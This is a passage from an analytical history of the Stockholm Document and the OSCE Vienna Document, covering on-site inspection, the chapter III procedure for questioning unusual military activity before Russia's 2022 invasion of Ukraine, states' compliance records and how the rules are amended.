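He also had a practical reason to want success in Stockholm. In June 1986 the Warsaw Pact proposed large cuts in conventional forces, with on-site checks and control posts at railway junctions, airports and ports. In July, Kosaka notes, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told the Americans that Moscow was willing to move on to the conference's planned second stage, on disarmament. Failure to agree on inspection would have made those talks less likely and the June offer less believable.

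Soviet policy had become more open only on particular points. According to the Los Angeles Times, Grinevsky told reporters he was proud that his country had led in "concessions to common sense and peace". Yet Barry complained to Congress that the Soviet side would not even name the divisions taking part in an exercise, which Western states had done in their notices since 1975.

Small quotas made the concession easier to accept. The Soviet Union had to admit at most three 48-hour inspections a year, or six days in total, each with no more than four inspectors for a territory that stretched to the Urals. The exclusion of military installations also helped, because it kept inspectors out of the places where the Soviet Union had most to hide. The hard bargaining over quotas and aircraft shows that Moscow cared about such limits. But it could have proposed them in 1984, and instead it rejected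 the principle of on-site inspection until 1986. The limits therefore don't explain why Gorbachev made the decision, though they help to explain why the generals could accept it.

Reciprocity only partly explains why the Soviet Union accepted inspection. Soviet officers gained the right to inspect NATO forces in Europe, including American ones, and soon used it, but the rules left out American territory and independent naval exercises. The terms were therefore more demanding for the Soviet Union than for the United States. Savranskaya and Blanton see a similar pattern in the INF Treaty, which they call "hugely unequal" but which Soviet leaders thought served their country's interest.

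The Stockholm Document cut no forces. This was surely a relief to the armed forces, but it made inspection harder to accept under traditional Soviet doctrine, because Moscow called inspection without disarmament spying. Soviet leaders had to abandon that principle first. Kokeyev and Androsov explain that once the government wanted measures of real military importance, it concluded that such measures would be meaningless without verification. As serving officials they were defending current policy, but their account fits the sequence of events.

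### What the political form made easier

The clearest benefit of the politically binding form was that no legislature could block or delay the document. Senator Alfonse D'Amato, who chaired the hearing in October 1986, told Barry that he doubted the Soviet Union would keep its promises and worried that the agreement would push human rights aside. If the document had been a treaty, he and other senators could have withheld consent or demanded concessions on human rights in exchange for it.

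The idea that the Senate would have held up a Stockholm treaty is conjecture. The Senate approved the much more demanding INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and that treaty entered into force within six months of signature, so a determined president could evidently get an arms agreement through quickly.

The larger risk came from the number of countries. If each government had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying within a year, independently of the others, the chance that two governments would both do so would be about 96 per cent, but the chance that all thirty-five would do so would be only about 49 per cent. The 98 per cent figure is invented, and a treaty could have required fewer ratifications, but the calculation shows why avoiding ratification mattered more in Stockholm than in a treaty between two powers.

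There is also reasonable evidence that the non-treaty form helped the two sides reach agreement. In 1985 the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty on the non-use of force. The West agreed only to restate the principle in the political document. Barry described this part of the text as largely Western in content and put little faith in its generalities. A separate treaty would have given the Soviet Union more of what it had asked for and required Western governments to defend those generalities before their parliaments. Western governments probably found the political version easier to accept, though this is inferred from the outcome.

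There is much less evidence that the generals tolerated inspectors because the promise was not legally binding. The disputes that Lundin, Kosaka and Hotta describe were about secrecy and military freedom of action, not legal status. Akhromeyev fought the proposal in the Politburo as if the Soviet Union would have to honour it. He also had reason to consider its effect on other negotiations. *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the agreement set precedents for the talks on nuclear and chemical weapons. Once Soviet officers had escorted foreign inspectors through the countryside near Minsk, Moscow would find it difficult to argue in those talks that inspection was simply espionage, whatever the document's legal status.

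## Questioning a state about unusual military activity

In 1990 the participating States added a procedure for asking a government to explain unusual activity by its forces. Inspectors can report that tanks are present, but nobody has to tell them why. The procedure is now in chapter III of the 2011 Vienna Document, which covers risk reduction. Ukraine used it in 2014, 2021 and 2022 to ask about Russian forces near its borders and on its territory, and never got an answer it considered adequate.

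### From a written question to a meeting of all states

Paragraph 16 covers military activities that are "unusual and unscheduled", militarily significant and away from the troops' normal peacetime locations. Another participating State that is worried about such an activity can take up to three steps:

1. It sends a request for an explanation and gives its reasons. The other state must reply within 48 hours, answering the questions and adding anything else that would dispel the concern. All participating States receive copies of the request and the reply.
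2. If the reply does not satisfy it, it can ask for a meeting with the other state within a further 48 hours. The country chairing the OSCE presides, and other interested states can attend.
3. Either side can then ask for a meeting of all participating States, again within 48 hours. The Forum for Security Co-operation and the Permanent Council, the OSCE's regular political body, hold it jointly. They assess the situation and recommend ways to stabilise it and halt the activities that caused the concern.

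The final meeting cannot order a state to do anything. Even a joint recommendation needs consensus, so the state under discussion can block it. The others can then only put their own recommendations on record.

Russia has argued that the procedure does not apply to activities too small to require advance notice. The U.S. Mission to the OSCE replied that a state can ask about a force of any size. At a meeting six days before the invasion of Ukraine, Sweden added that the state receiving a question does not get to judge whether the concern is justified (OSCE, *85th (Special) Joint Meeting*, 2022). The American and Swedish reading fits the text better, because the procedure is based on the asking state's concern and has no size threshold. But the document does not define "militarily significant", so a reluctant government can dispute whether an activity qualifies.

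Paragraph 17 deals with hazardous military incidents, such as a shell landing on the wrong side of a border. Each state names a contact point, and the state whose forces were involved should quickly tell the others what it knows, so that a neighbour does not mistake an accident for an attack.

Under paragraph 18, a government can invite other states to visit an area that worries them. The invitation should include the states known to have concerns, but the government makes the arrangements itself and can decline to hold a visit, whereas it could not refuse an inspection.

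### Ukraine's invitations and the seizure at Sloviansk

Belarus's delegation to the OSCE listed several uses of the procedure in 1991, one in 1999 and three in 2008 (*Statement by the delegation of Belarus*, 2022). In 1999, Belarus itself questioned a number of states about NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and it complained that some never replied. Georgia and Russia both used the procedure in 2008, the year of their war, so Russia had not always objected to it.

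Ukraine invoked the procedure in 2014. According to Ukraine's account in the OSCE's *81e séance (spéciale) commune* (2021), Russia concealed its real reasons for stationing forces along the border and refused to take part in consultations. Russia then annexed Crimea, and war began in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine.

Ukraine could not make Russia admit visitors, but it could invite them to Ukrainian territory. DW's *Clear demand from Berlin* (2014) counted four invited inspection teams between the beginning of March and late April, and a fifth, led by Canada, had arrived. The visitors could go only where armed men let them, and in early March men at roadblocks had kept unarmed military observers out of Crimea.

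On 25 April separatists stopped a bus carrying a German-led inspection team on the outskirts of Sloviansk, a town they controlled in the Donbas. The team consisted of three German soldiers and their interpreter, along with a Czech, a Dane, a Pole and a Swede. Five Ukrainian soldiers were escorting them. The captors answered to Vyacheslav Ponomaryov, the town's self-proclaimed mayor, and accused the inspectors of spying. On 27 April they paraded the foreigners before the press, and the colonel in charge said the team were Ponomaryov's "guests". The German government called them hostages. The Swede, who had diabetes, was released that day. The other seven and the Ukrainians were released on 3 May. RFE/RL reported that a Kremlin envoy, Vladimir Lukin, had intervened.

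Many reports called the captives OSCE observers. The OSCE had its own civilian monitors in Ukraine at the time, and it had to explain that individual states had sent this team under the Vienna Document. VICE News' *Unrest in Eastern Ukraine escalates as separatists collect bargaining chips* (2014) reproduced the organisation's messages.

The document relies on the host government to protect its visitors, and Kyiv had lost control of Sloviansk. Diplomatic passports gave little protection against armed men whose leaders had never accepted the document. According to The Moscow Times (2014), Russia's ambassador to the OSCE, Andrei Kelin, called it "extremely irresponsible" to send military monitors into such a place. The risk was real, but he was criticizing the victims. The German foreign ministry complained that Moscow had promised to help but had given no clear sign that it found the seizure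 unacceptable.

### April 2021

On 7 April 2021 Ukraine asked Russia to explain a military build-up near their border and in Crimea. Russia replied within the 48 hours allowed, but Ukraine found the answer too formal and thin to dispel its concerns. Representatives of 39 states attended consultations on 10 April, but Russia stayed away. The UK government's *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3* quotes Russia's explanation that it saw "no reason for the implementation of procedures".

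A Russian delegate spoke at the meeting of all states on 14 April, although the United States regretted Russia's absence in a statement presumably drafted beforehand. According to the OSCE journal, Russia described the activity as planned training at the end of the winter period, on its own territory and too small to require notification. It said the detail of its answers matched the credibility of Ukraine's questions. It also accused Ukraine of having kept up to 70,000 troops in action in the Donbas for seven years without notifying anyone or inviting observers. Russia opposed adopting any recommendations, so the meeting could not adopt a joint one.

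The United States pointed out that Russia itself had declared more than 17,000 troops in Crimea, so an exercise involving little more than half of them would have passed the threshold of 9,000. It estimated that Russia had moved another 15,000 to 25,000 troops into Crimea or closer to Ukraine's borders.

Russia's defence minister soon announced that some of the troops would withdraw. In a statement of 29 April, circulated by the OSCE (2021), Ukraine noted the announcement but remained concerned. Four weeks later, *Russia's Ongoing Aggression Against Ukraine and Illegal Occupation of Crimea* (U.S. Mission to the OSCE, 2021) reported that significant Russian forces were still in place. The attention in Vienna may have contributed to the announcement, but the record contains no evidence of a connection.

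Russia did let in a Swiss inspection team that spring, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The team inspected areas in Voronezh and Belgorod, two regions near Ukraine's eastern border. Russia was therefore more willing to let inspectors see some of its troops than to explain why they were there. An explanation, unlike an inspection, would have committed Moscow to a stated purpose and a date for the troops' return.

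### February 2022

Two requests overlapped in February 2022. On 9 February Lithuania, also acting for Latvia and Estonia, questioned Belarus about Allied Resolve (also called Union Resolve), its joint exercise with Russia. Two days later Ukraine asked Russia about its forces near Ukraine's border and in Crimea.

| Asked by and about | Request | Reply | Consultations | Meeting of all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
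| Ukraine, about Russia (2021) | 7 April | 9 April | 10 April, Russia absent | 14 April, Russia present |
| Baltic states, about Belarus (2022) | 9 February | 11 February | 14 February, Belarus present, Russia absent | 16 February, Belarus present, Russia absent |
| Ukraine, about Russia (2022) | 11 February | After the 48-hour deadline, according to Ukraine | 15 February, Russia absent | 18 February, Russia absent |

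Belarus took part throughout but said its presence did not mean it accepted the use of the procedure. It replied that the exercise was below the thresholds for notification, and pointed to its briefings for foreign attachés, press tours and invitation to Lithuania and Latvia to send observers. The OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022), the journal of the 16 February meeting, records that Lithuania welcomed the invitation but did not accept it as a substitute for the agreed measures. The Baltic states still wanted to know how many troops were involved, what major weapons they had and when the Russian troops would return home.

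The claim about thresholds was hard to believe. A Belarusian general had said in January that almost all of his country's armed forces would take part. Belarus also said that some Russian units were doing tasks outside the exercise, but did not give their numbers. The Americans quoted Belarus as calling these tasks "border defence measures". Belarus had also refused a Latvian inspection, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, although it still hosted the exercise.

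Ukraine's questions to Russia were just as specific, covering the purpose, exact location and end dates of the activity, and the units and equipment involved, Interfax-Ukraine reported. According to Suspilne, Ukraine's foreign ministry told reporters that Russia's letter came too late and lacked substance. The Russian Foreign Ministry said Russia could have ignored the request because of its wording on Crimea, but answered that it was conducting no "unusual" activities near Ukraine. On 14 February, Russia wrote that it would not attend any meetings and opposed any decisions that might be made there.

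Forty-four states attended the consultations the next day. At the 18 February meeting they asked Russia to state when each unit would return to base and to host a visit to the border areas. The Americans wanted the visit to include a helicopter flight. Ukraine pointed out that Russia had ignored similar recommendations in April 2021, and asked that the meeting not end with another list of recommendations. No joint decision appears in the journal. Russia invaded on 24 February, thirteen days after Ukraine's request.

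### Whether the procedure failed

By the time of these meetings, governments could find the troops without Russia's answers. At the 18 February meeting, the United States estimated that there were between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. Ukraine counted between 126,500 and 150,000 troops. The American figure was higher partly because it included Russia's National Guard and the Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine. Canada cited publicly available satellite pictures that showed more units moving towards the border. The United States also said it had learned weeks earlier of a Russian plan to fake a Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion.

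Russia's intentions were harder to establish. Moscow was announcing that some units were returning home. Germany and France told the meeting that they would hold Russia to its word but had not yet seen convincing action. Satellites could not show what President Putin would order, so a truthful answer to Ukraine's request would have been valuable, but a government planning a surprise attack will not give one.

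The procedure was designed to clear up misunderstandings, and in February 2022 there was none to clear up, so it is unfair to call it a failure on the grounds that Russia invaded. The SIPRI yearbook for 2023 similarly concludes that conventional arms control in general cannot prevent a war that one side wants but can give early warning of it. A better reason to doubt the procedure is Belarus's claim that it had never done any good and had only raised tensions. Belarus had an obvious motive for saying so, and governments that expect a friendly answer probably just telephone, which leaves the worst cases for chapter III. Still, none of the exchanges of 2014, 2021 and 2022 dispelled the concern that prompted it.

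Defenders of the procedure reply that a refusal to answer is informative. Britain told the 18 February meeting that the only logical conclusion from Russia's repeated refusals was that its intentions were "malign". Alex Tiersky, an adviser at the US Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, made a more modest case in Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022). He expected false answers, but thought the questions were worth asking because they would show that Russia was being dishonest when it blamed others for the escalation.

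A refusal is stronger evidence of a coming attack when the government rarely refuses at other times. Suppose an observer puts the probability of attack at 50 per cent and expects a state planning one to refuse 95 per cent of the time. If that state would also refuse 80 per cent of the time when it was only applying pressure, a refusal raises the probability of attack to just 54 per cent. If it would otherwise refuse only 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 90 per cent. These percentages are invented, but Russia was much closer to the first case. It had boycotted the consultations in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring. By 2022 its absence was close to normal behaviour, and Britain based its conclusion more on the troops than on that absence.

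This objection is weaker against Tiersky's argument. The requests gave 44 governments, many of them without spy satellites, a common list of questions and a written record of who had declined to answer them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likewise credits the Vienna Document with making it easier to call out the build-up publicly. This probably helped governments agree on who was responsible once the war began, though they would surely have reached the same view without it.

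Belarus's good attendance was no more reliable a guide, since part of the invasion force set out from its territory. The date of the Russians' departure was the easiest of the Baltic states' questions to check afterwards. Belarus did not give a date in Vienna, but on 16 February its foreign minister said publicly that no Russian soldier would stay after the exercise. On 20 February, the day the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that the troops were staying. That broken promise, four days before the attack, was a clearer warning than Russia's silence.

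## How well states complied, and what happened when they stopped

The participating States do not publish the data and calendars they exchange under the Vienna Document, so outsiders depend on what governments say about one another. The fullest public record is the arms control report that the U.S. Department of State sends to Congress each year. The department uses "compliance" and "violation" only for treaties, and reports "non-adherence" when a state breaks a political commitment.

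These findings are one party's judgment and rest partly on intelligence the department does not release. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for offering little evidence. The department also judges its own government, and found no American breach of any arms control agreement in 2024. Its findings are most reliable on simple matters such as whether a state sent its data in December, because every other government would notice a mistake.

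### From the first inspections to the 2000s

*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020) reviews 35 years of these American assessments. Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, finds that Moscow's record followed its relations with the West, improving after the Cold War and worsening as the rivalry returned. The review also covers other arms control agreements, so it is only a rough guide to compliance with the Vienna Document. The early record under the Stockholm rules fits this pattern. The rules took effect as relations were improving, and Britain reported no evidence of non-compliance after the first nine inspections.

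The system worked less well during the wars of the 1990s. In December 1994 Russia sent an army into Chechnya, a republic in the North Caucasus that had declared independence. The force was far larger than the 9,000 troops that normally require notice, but Russia gave none. It regarded the war as an internal matter. The Vienna Document has no exemption for operations at home, but its notice rules were designed for exercises, and no government will announce an assault 42 days ahead. Other governments protested but continued to exchange data with Russia.

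The participating States imposed their most severe penalty on Yugoslavia, suspending it from the CSCE in July 1992 over its part in the Bosnian war and readmitting it only in November 2000. The suspension was a strong political signal, but it also meant that the regime did not cover one of the armies that Yugoslavia's neighbours most needed to know about.

By the 2000s the exchange had become routine. OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency* describes officials from 56 participating States gathering in Vienna each December to hand over their data. Uzbekistan, however, sent its data for 2003 about two months late and has sent none since. The lapse drew little attention, probably because few governments saw the Uzbek army as a threat.

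### Selective compliance after 2014

After it annexed Crimea, Russia continued to send annual data and admit inspectors, but it also held snap exercises and kept the declared size of others just below the threshold at which it had to invite observers. According to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022), the American report on 2021 accused Russia of applying the Vienna Document selectively.

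That charge covers both Russia's snap exercises, which it could defend on the wording of the rules, and its omission of equipment from its data, which was a plainer breach. The U.S. State Department (2023) found that Russia's data for January 2022 omitted the same aircraft as in earlier years, as well as the BRM-1K, an armoured fighting vehicle. The data also omitted Russian forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that Russia recognises as independent states.

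Selective compliance benefited Moscow, which still received the other states' data and could inspect their exercises while revealing less about its own forces. Western governments complained every year but kept to the rules, because partial Russian data and occasional inspections were more useful to them than nothing.

Other states besides Russia also fell short in these years. Kyrgyzstan last sent data for January 2014. Armenia stopped in 2020, the year of its war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Russia accuses Ukraine of breaking about twenty provisions of the document in 2014. *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments* (Kravchenko, 2025), a statement by a member of the Russian delegation in Vienna, repeats this charge without listing the provisions.

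### The pandemic and the break of 2022

COVID-19 initially gave governments a good reason to stop on-site visits, because inspectors cross borders, share vehicles with their escorts and eat in barracks. But no outside body decided when the emergency was over, so each government could decide when to end its own pause.

On 10 January 2022 Latvia told Russia that it wanted to inspect an area starting in Bryansk, near the point where Russia, Belarus and Ukraine meet. Russia accepted the next day. On 21 January it cancelled the visit, citing a new wave of infections. On 24 February, the day it invaded Ukraine, it extended the pause until 21 March, and in May it made the pause indefinite. The State Department suggests that the March date may mean Russia expected a short war, but this is speculation.

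Russia also gave no notice of the forces it was assembling. In February it told Ukraine that it was conducting no significant activity that it had to provide information about under the document. The State Department tested this claim by counting battalion tactical groups, the units of about 750 soldiers that the Russian army was then using for deployments. It counted almost 60 in three roughly equal concentrations, in Belarus, near the Russian city of Belgorod and in Crimea. The table shows the department's estimates for two of these concentrations, based on the groups' nominal strength.

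| | Near Belgorod | Crimea | Threshold for notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion tactical groups | 22 | 18 | – |
| Troops | 16,500 | 13,500 | 9,000 |
| Tanks | 220 | 180 | 250 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 660 | 540 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces | 396 | 324 | 250 |

Reaching any one of these thresholds requires notice. To stay below 9,000 troops, the 22 groups near Belgorod would have had to average no more than 409 soldiers each, little more than half their nominal strength. They would also have had to leave behind more than a third of their artillery. Many Russian units were short of men in 2022, but it is hard to believe that an army about to invade was this short in every category. The department concluded that all three concentrations had almost certainly required notice, and that Russia should also have invited observers to the one near Belgorod.

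### Two accounts of who stopped first

The German Federal Foreign Office says the break began with Russia's temporary suspension in January 2022, which became permanent in March after the invasion. Russia blames other states. Mamul.am, an Armenian news site, describes a letter of 16 January 2023 from Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of the Russian delegation to the Vienna military talks. He wrote that Russia would not send data for 2023 because Ukraine had refused to take part in the exchange and Czechia had suspended its obligations towards Russia. A second letter, on 15 January 2024, gave similar reasons for withholding the 2024 data.

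The German and Russian accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different measures. The German account starts with inspections, which Russia stopped before the war. The Russian letters concern the annual data, which Russia last sent in December 2021 and first withheld a year later. Douglas (2025), who interviewed military advisers and OSCE staff for *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security*, says that Ukraine announced after the invasion that it would stop reporting. Other states then stopped sending information to Russia and Belarus. Russia is therefore right that some governments withheld data before it did.

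But those governments were responding to an invasion that Russia had prepared without giving notice and after cancelling an inspection near the border. Russia also withheld its data from states that had done nothing to provoke this. According to the U.S. State Department (2024), many states, including the United States, sent Russia their data for 2023 and received nothing in return.

Kravchenko answered this objection in a June 2025 statement, arguing that any data Russia sent to compliant states would inevitably reach those that were not complying. Kravchenko also accused Western governments of passing information about Russian sites to a "third party", clearly meaning Ukraine, which used it for strikes. A country at war has an obvious reason to keep the location of its brigades secret, and Ukraine withholds its own data for the same reason. This explains why Russia will not resume the exchange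 while the war lasts, but it does not excuse the cancelled inspection or the missing notices of early 2022, when Ukraine was not carrying out strikes on Russia.

Russia never formally withdrew from the Vienna Document, so neither account mentions a withdrawal. The document has no procedure for leaving, and Kravchenko still professed "all due respect" for it in 2025.

### The findings for 2024

The State Department's report of April 2025 found that four states had not adhered to the document in 2024.

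| State | Date of the forces in its last data | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 1 January 2003 | None reported |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1 January 2014 | None reported, but not connected to the OSCE's communications network |
| Armenia | 1 January 2020 | Conflict with Azerbaijan |
| Russia | 1 January 2022 | Other states' suspension towards Russia |

Russia, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia all failed to send data, but other governments should interpret these failures differently. Russia openly refused and gave reasons, so the others know that it is making a political choice. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan have mostly been silent, which could be due to secrecy, a shortage of trained staff or indifference. Armenia announced in 2020 that its data would be delayed, without saying for how long, and repeated this in later years. A five-year delay amounts to a polite refusal. Armenia also said in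 July 2020 that it could not accept inspectors from Turkey, Azerbaijan's main ally.

Late reporting is usually less serious. In 2023 Azerbaijan held a large exercise without giving notice, breaching the rule that each state must announce at least one exercise a year even if none reaches the thresholds. American officials raised the matter in Baku that December, and Azerbaijan then gave notice of the exercise, which was already over. The notice came too late to serve as a warning, but it showed that Azerbaijan still accepted the rule. The department found no breach by Azerbaijan in 2024.

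Turkmenistan's compliance improved, with the country submitting its annual reports for 2024 and accepting every inspection, including one by a Lithuanian-led team with American members. Belarus also had no new compliance problems that year, but the department kept open three findings from 2022: that Belarus had not properly notified other states of the concentration of Russian forces on its territory, had not invited observers to it, and had not answered the Baltic states in good faith. Because Belarus cannot now give the warning it failed to give in 2022, only an admission or a change of policy could close these findings.

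Armenia, Poland, Russia and Tajikistan still had official pandemic pauses at the end of 2024, more than a year and a half after the World Health Organization declared the global emergency over. Tajikistan nevertheless accepted an inspection requested by Greece and the United States, and Poland voluntarily invited observers to a military activity. No state asked to inspect Armenia, Poland or Russia that year, so it is unclear whether they would have refused.

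Poland's pause complicates the Western case. In 2022 the State Department called Russia's pandemic justification unconvincing, yet it made no finding against Poland for citing the same disease two years later. Unlike Russia, Poland was not preparing an invasion, and it understandably wanted to keep some inspectors out because it borders Ukraine, Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. But that is a security reason, not the medical one Poland gave, and a neutral judge would probably have criticised both governments.

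Elsewhere the system continued to work. Douglas reports that inspections and other visits still take place every week and divides the participating States into three groups. A large majority carry out their commitments reliably. Some, mainly on NATO's eastern border, formally apply the document but no longer send sensitive information to certain states. The rest respond selectively or not at all.

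### What holds a political commitment together

No court can enforce the document, so states rely partly on reciprocity. This deters a government from breaking the rules only if it values what the others would withhold in return. In early 2022 Russia evidently cared more about concealing its plans than about seeing NATO's data.

After some governments cut Russia off, it could present its own refusal as a response and extend it to everyone. Russia now keeps a list of other states' lapses. Kravchenko complains that Czechia, Estonia, France and Germany did not send Russia certain invitations to observe military activities in 2025, and gives a reference number for each missing notice. According to the list, Czechia, Ukraine and Ireland had not reported their quotas for evaluation visits, and twelve other states, including Germany, Britain and the United States, had reported theirs late. If the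 list is accurate, missed deadlines are common among governments that regard themselves as compliant. The American report on the previous year mentions no late notices by NATO members.

Publicity is the other main pressure on states to comply. When a state misses an exchange, the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC) sends it a reminder. Estonia, which held the chair in spring 2025, sent Russia three such letters in May. Russia answered all three, giving explanations but no data. The chair normally circulates Russia's replies to all participating States. Kravchenko asked whether anyone else answers such letters.

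A digital reporting system introduced in 2024 may have done more to improve accuracy. Douglas's interviewees said that its display makes errors stand out and that governments now enter data more carefully.

The first Vienna Document also created a yearly meeting to assess how states were applying it, according to *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy analysis. At the meeting, a delegation can ask in front of all the others why a notice never came. But the forum works by consensus, so one government can obstruct its calendar, and Kravchenko accuses Western states of anonymously blocking annual events. Douglas found that the FSC's working groups no longer meet and that OSCE staff hold informal workshops instead.

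This kind of pressure works on governments that have no strong reason to resist it. American diplomats offered help and training to several Central Asian states, and Turkmenistan responded well. Kyrgyzstan received an American delegation in Bishkek in October 2022, and Uzbekistan was offered a joint group of experts, but neither had resumed sending data by the end of 2024. Uzbekistan has now gone more than twenty years without reporting and has faced no visible consequences.

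Professional habit also matters. Douglas found that arms control inspectors and military advisers still value the procedures, even where politicians dismiss them as "fair-weather instruments". This support is fragile because several governments have cut their inspection staff and experienced officers are moving to other posts. Their successors have known the OSCE only in crisis.

### Whether a treaty would have lasted longer

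Russia and the United States also belonged to three legally binding treaties on neighbouring subjects, and both countries have stopped applying all three.

| Agreement | Russia stopped | United States stopped | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 2019 | 2019 | Ended on 2 August 2019 |
| Treaty on Open Skies | December 2021 | November 2020 | In force among the remaining members |
| CFE Treaty | Suspended in December 2007, withdrew in November 2023 | Towards Russia in November 2011, towards all in December 2023 | No longer applied by Russia or the United States |
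| Vienna Document | Inspections in January 2022, data in December 2022 | Did not stop | Applied by most states |

The INF Treaty collapsed over an alleged violation. The Washington Times (2020) summarises the American case that Russia had secretly built and deployed a banned ground-launched missile, the SSC-8, which led the Trump administration to announce in 2019 that it would leave the treaty. Russia denied that the missile's range exceeded the limit and accused the United States of violations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither government could use them to settle the dispute.

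The United States left Open Skies because Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and along part of the Georgian border. Russia left a year later, saying that the remaining members would not guarantee to keep their photographs from the Americans. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007, mainly because NATO countries had not ratified the adapted version. When it withdrew on 7 November 2023, it blamed NATO's enlargement. The United States responded a month later by suspending the treaty towards every party, arguing that Russia's withdrawal and its war in Ukraine were a fundamental change of circumstances.

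Of these cases, the CFE Treaty is the closest to the Vienna Document, because both provided for data on army units in Europe and for visits to check that data. Although the treaty was legally binding, Russia stopped applying it fourteen years before it stopped admitting inspectors under the politically binding Vienna Document. *Militärische Vertrauensbildung zwischen Russland und dem Westen* (Douglas, April 2016) already described the CFE regime as no longer applied and turned to the Vienna Document and Open Skies instead.

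New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows more clearly what legal status adds. Russia suspended it in February 2023. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It justified these steps as countermeasures, the legal term for reprisals, and called them proportionate and reversible. Under the Vienna Document it would have needed no legal justification. The practical result was much the same, since inspections and the required data exchanges stopped. The treaty expired in February 2026, and CBS News noted that American and Russian officers were resuming their military dialogue at about the same time.

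This comparison is suggestive at best, because four or five agreements are a small sample and they are not independent cases, since the quarrel between Russia and the West damaged all of them. The treaties also required more of states than the Vienna Document did. A government that wanted the missiles banned by the INF Treaty had to leave or cheat, whereas the Vienna Document never prevented Russia from acquiring a weapon, so Russia had less to gain by abandoning it. The lack of an exit procedure also makes the document look more durable than it is, because a state can stop complying and remain a participant.

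A treaty's success should also be judged by what it achieved before it ended. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles covered by the INF Treaty within three years, and the treaty then lasted almost three more decades. A legally binding 1996 arms control agreement for the western Balkans still works, although the parties had just fought a war when they made it. The OSCE's *Counting weapons, building peace* reports more than 830 inspections under the agreement. The Balkan governments had a peace settlement to protect and outside powers watching closely, and these conditions probably explain the agreement's success better than its legal form does.

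Because the Vienna Document is politically rather than legally binding, Russia could rejoin it by sending its data one December and accepting the next inspection, while a return to Open Skies or the CFE Treaty would take a new legal act. So far Russia has shown little interest in returning. In December 2026 Yulia Zhdanova, the new head of its delegation to the Vienna military talks, questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in future arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

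## Changing the rules by consensus, and adding regional measures

Amendments to the Vienna Document go through the Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC), where a decision passes only if none of the 57 participating States objects. Russia stopped applying the document in 2022 but is still a participating State, so it can block any change to the text. Neighbouring states can agree extra measures among themselves without the other states' consent.

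### How an amendment takes effect

Until 2010 the states changed the document by negotiating a complete new edition. Russia's delegation has recalled that those talks followed the principle "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a dispute about one chapter could delay a finished change to another for years.

In May 2010 the forum adopted a quicker procedure, which Shakirov credits to a Russian initiative. The forum can now amend a single provision by a decision labelled "Vienna Document Plus". According to an OSCE article on the 2011 edition, such a decision takes effect on the day it is adopted, unless it gives another date, and replaces any equivalent provision in the existing text. The forum must also hold a special meeting at least every five years to reissue the whole document with these decisions included.

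The OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012) commits a state with no notifiable exercise in a calendar year to announce one major exercise below the thresholds, following the usual rules for notices. Armies had shrunk so much that many states no longer held exercises large enough to require notice, and could go for years without announcing any. The forum agreed to the change on 17 October 2012, and it took effect that day without a vote in any parliament. The new paragraph is numbered 46* to avoid renumbering the chapters after it.

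The new duty is light. Each state decides which exercise is significant enough to announce, so it can choose a routine one and leave another near a tense border unannounced. A state that split 40,000 troops into five exercises of 8,000 would have to announce only one, and none if it had already held a notifiable exercise that year. The rule covers only exercises on a state's own territory inside the zone, so it does not affect the United States or Canada. But it gives other governments something specific to complain about when a state announces nothing all year, as American officials did with Azerbaijan in 2023.

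### Four editions in nine years, then none for twelve

The states adopted four editions of the Vienna Document between November 1990 and November 1999, and the next one only in November 2011. A 2010 OSCE article suggests that the document was easier to adapt in the 1990s than the CFE Treaty because it set no limits on weapons and did not need lengthy ratification. But both were still true after 1999, when the revisions stopped, so they cannot have been enough to keep the revisions going.

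Governments lost interest at different times, and both Russia and Western states have at some point kept the rules as they were. In a statement attached to the OSCE's *928th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019), Russia said that Western states had neglected the Vienna Document in the 2000s, while it had made 25 proposals between 2003 and 2014. It also said that in 2009 the United States and several other countries had blocked a ministerial decision on modernisation proposed by Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. This is Russia's account, but Shakirov also describes Western indifference in those years. He adds that after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, some states refused to negotiate on the Vienna Document.

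Armies meanwhile shrank, but the thresholds and quotas stayed the same, so other governments received less information every year. According to the OSCE article, the deployments before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were too small to require observers under the 1999 edition. The number of evaluation visits had also fallen sharply, because states still accepted one visit for every 60 units and now had far fewer units.

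The 2011 edition did little about this. It combined nine decisions from 2010 and 2011, one of which asked inspectors to take account of the host's national and religious holidays. Spain later called the changes "cosmetic and procedural". At the time, the OSCE called the edition more than a technical update, mainly because of the new duty to reissue it regularly.

### The missed reissues of 2016 and 2021

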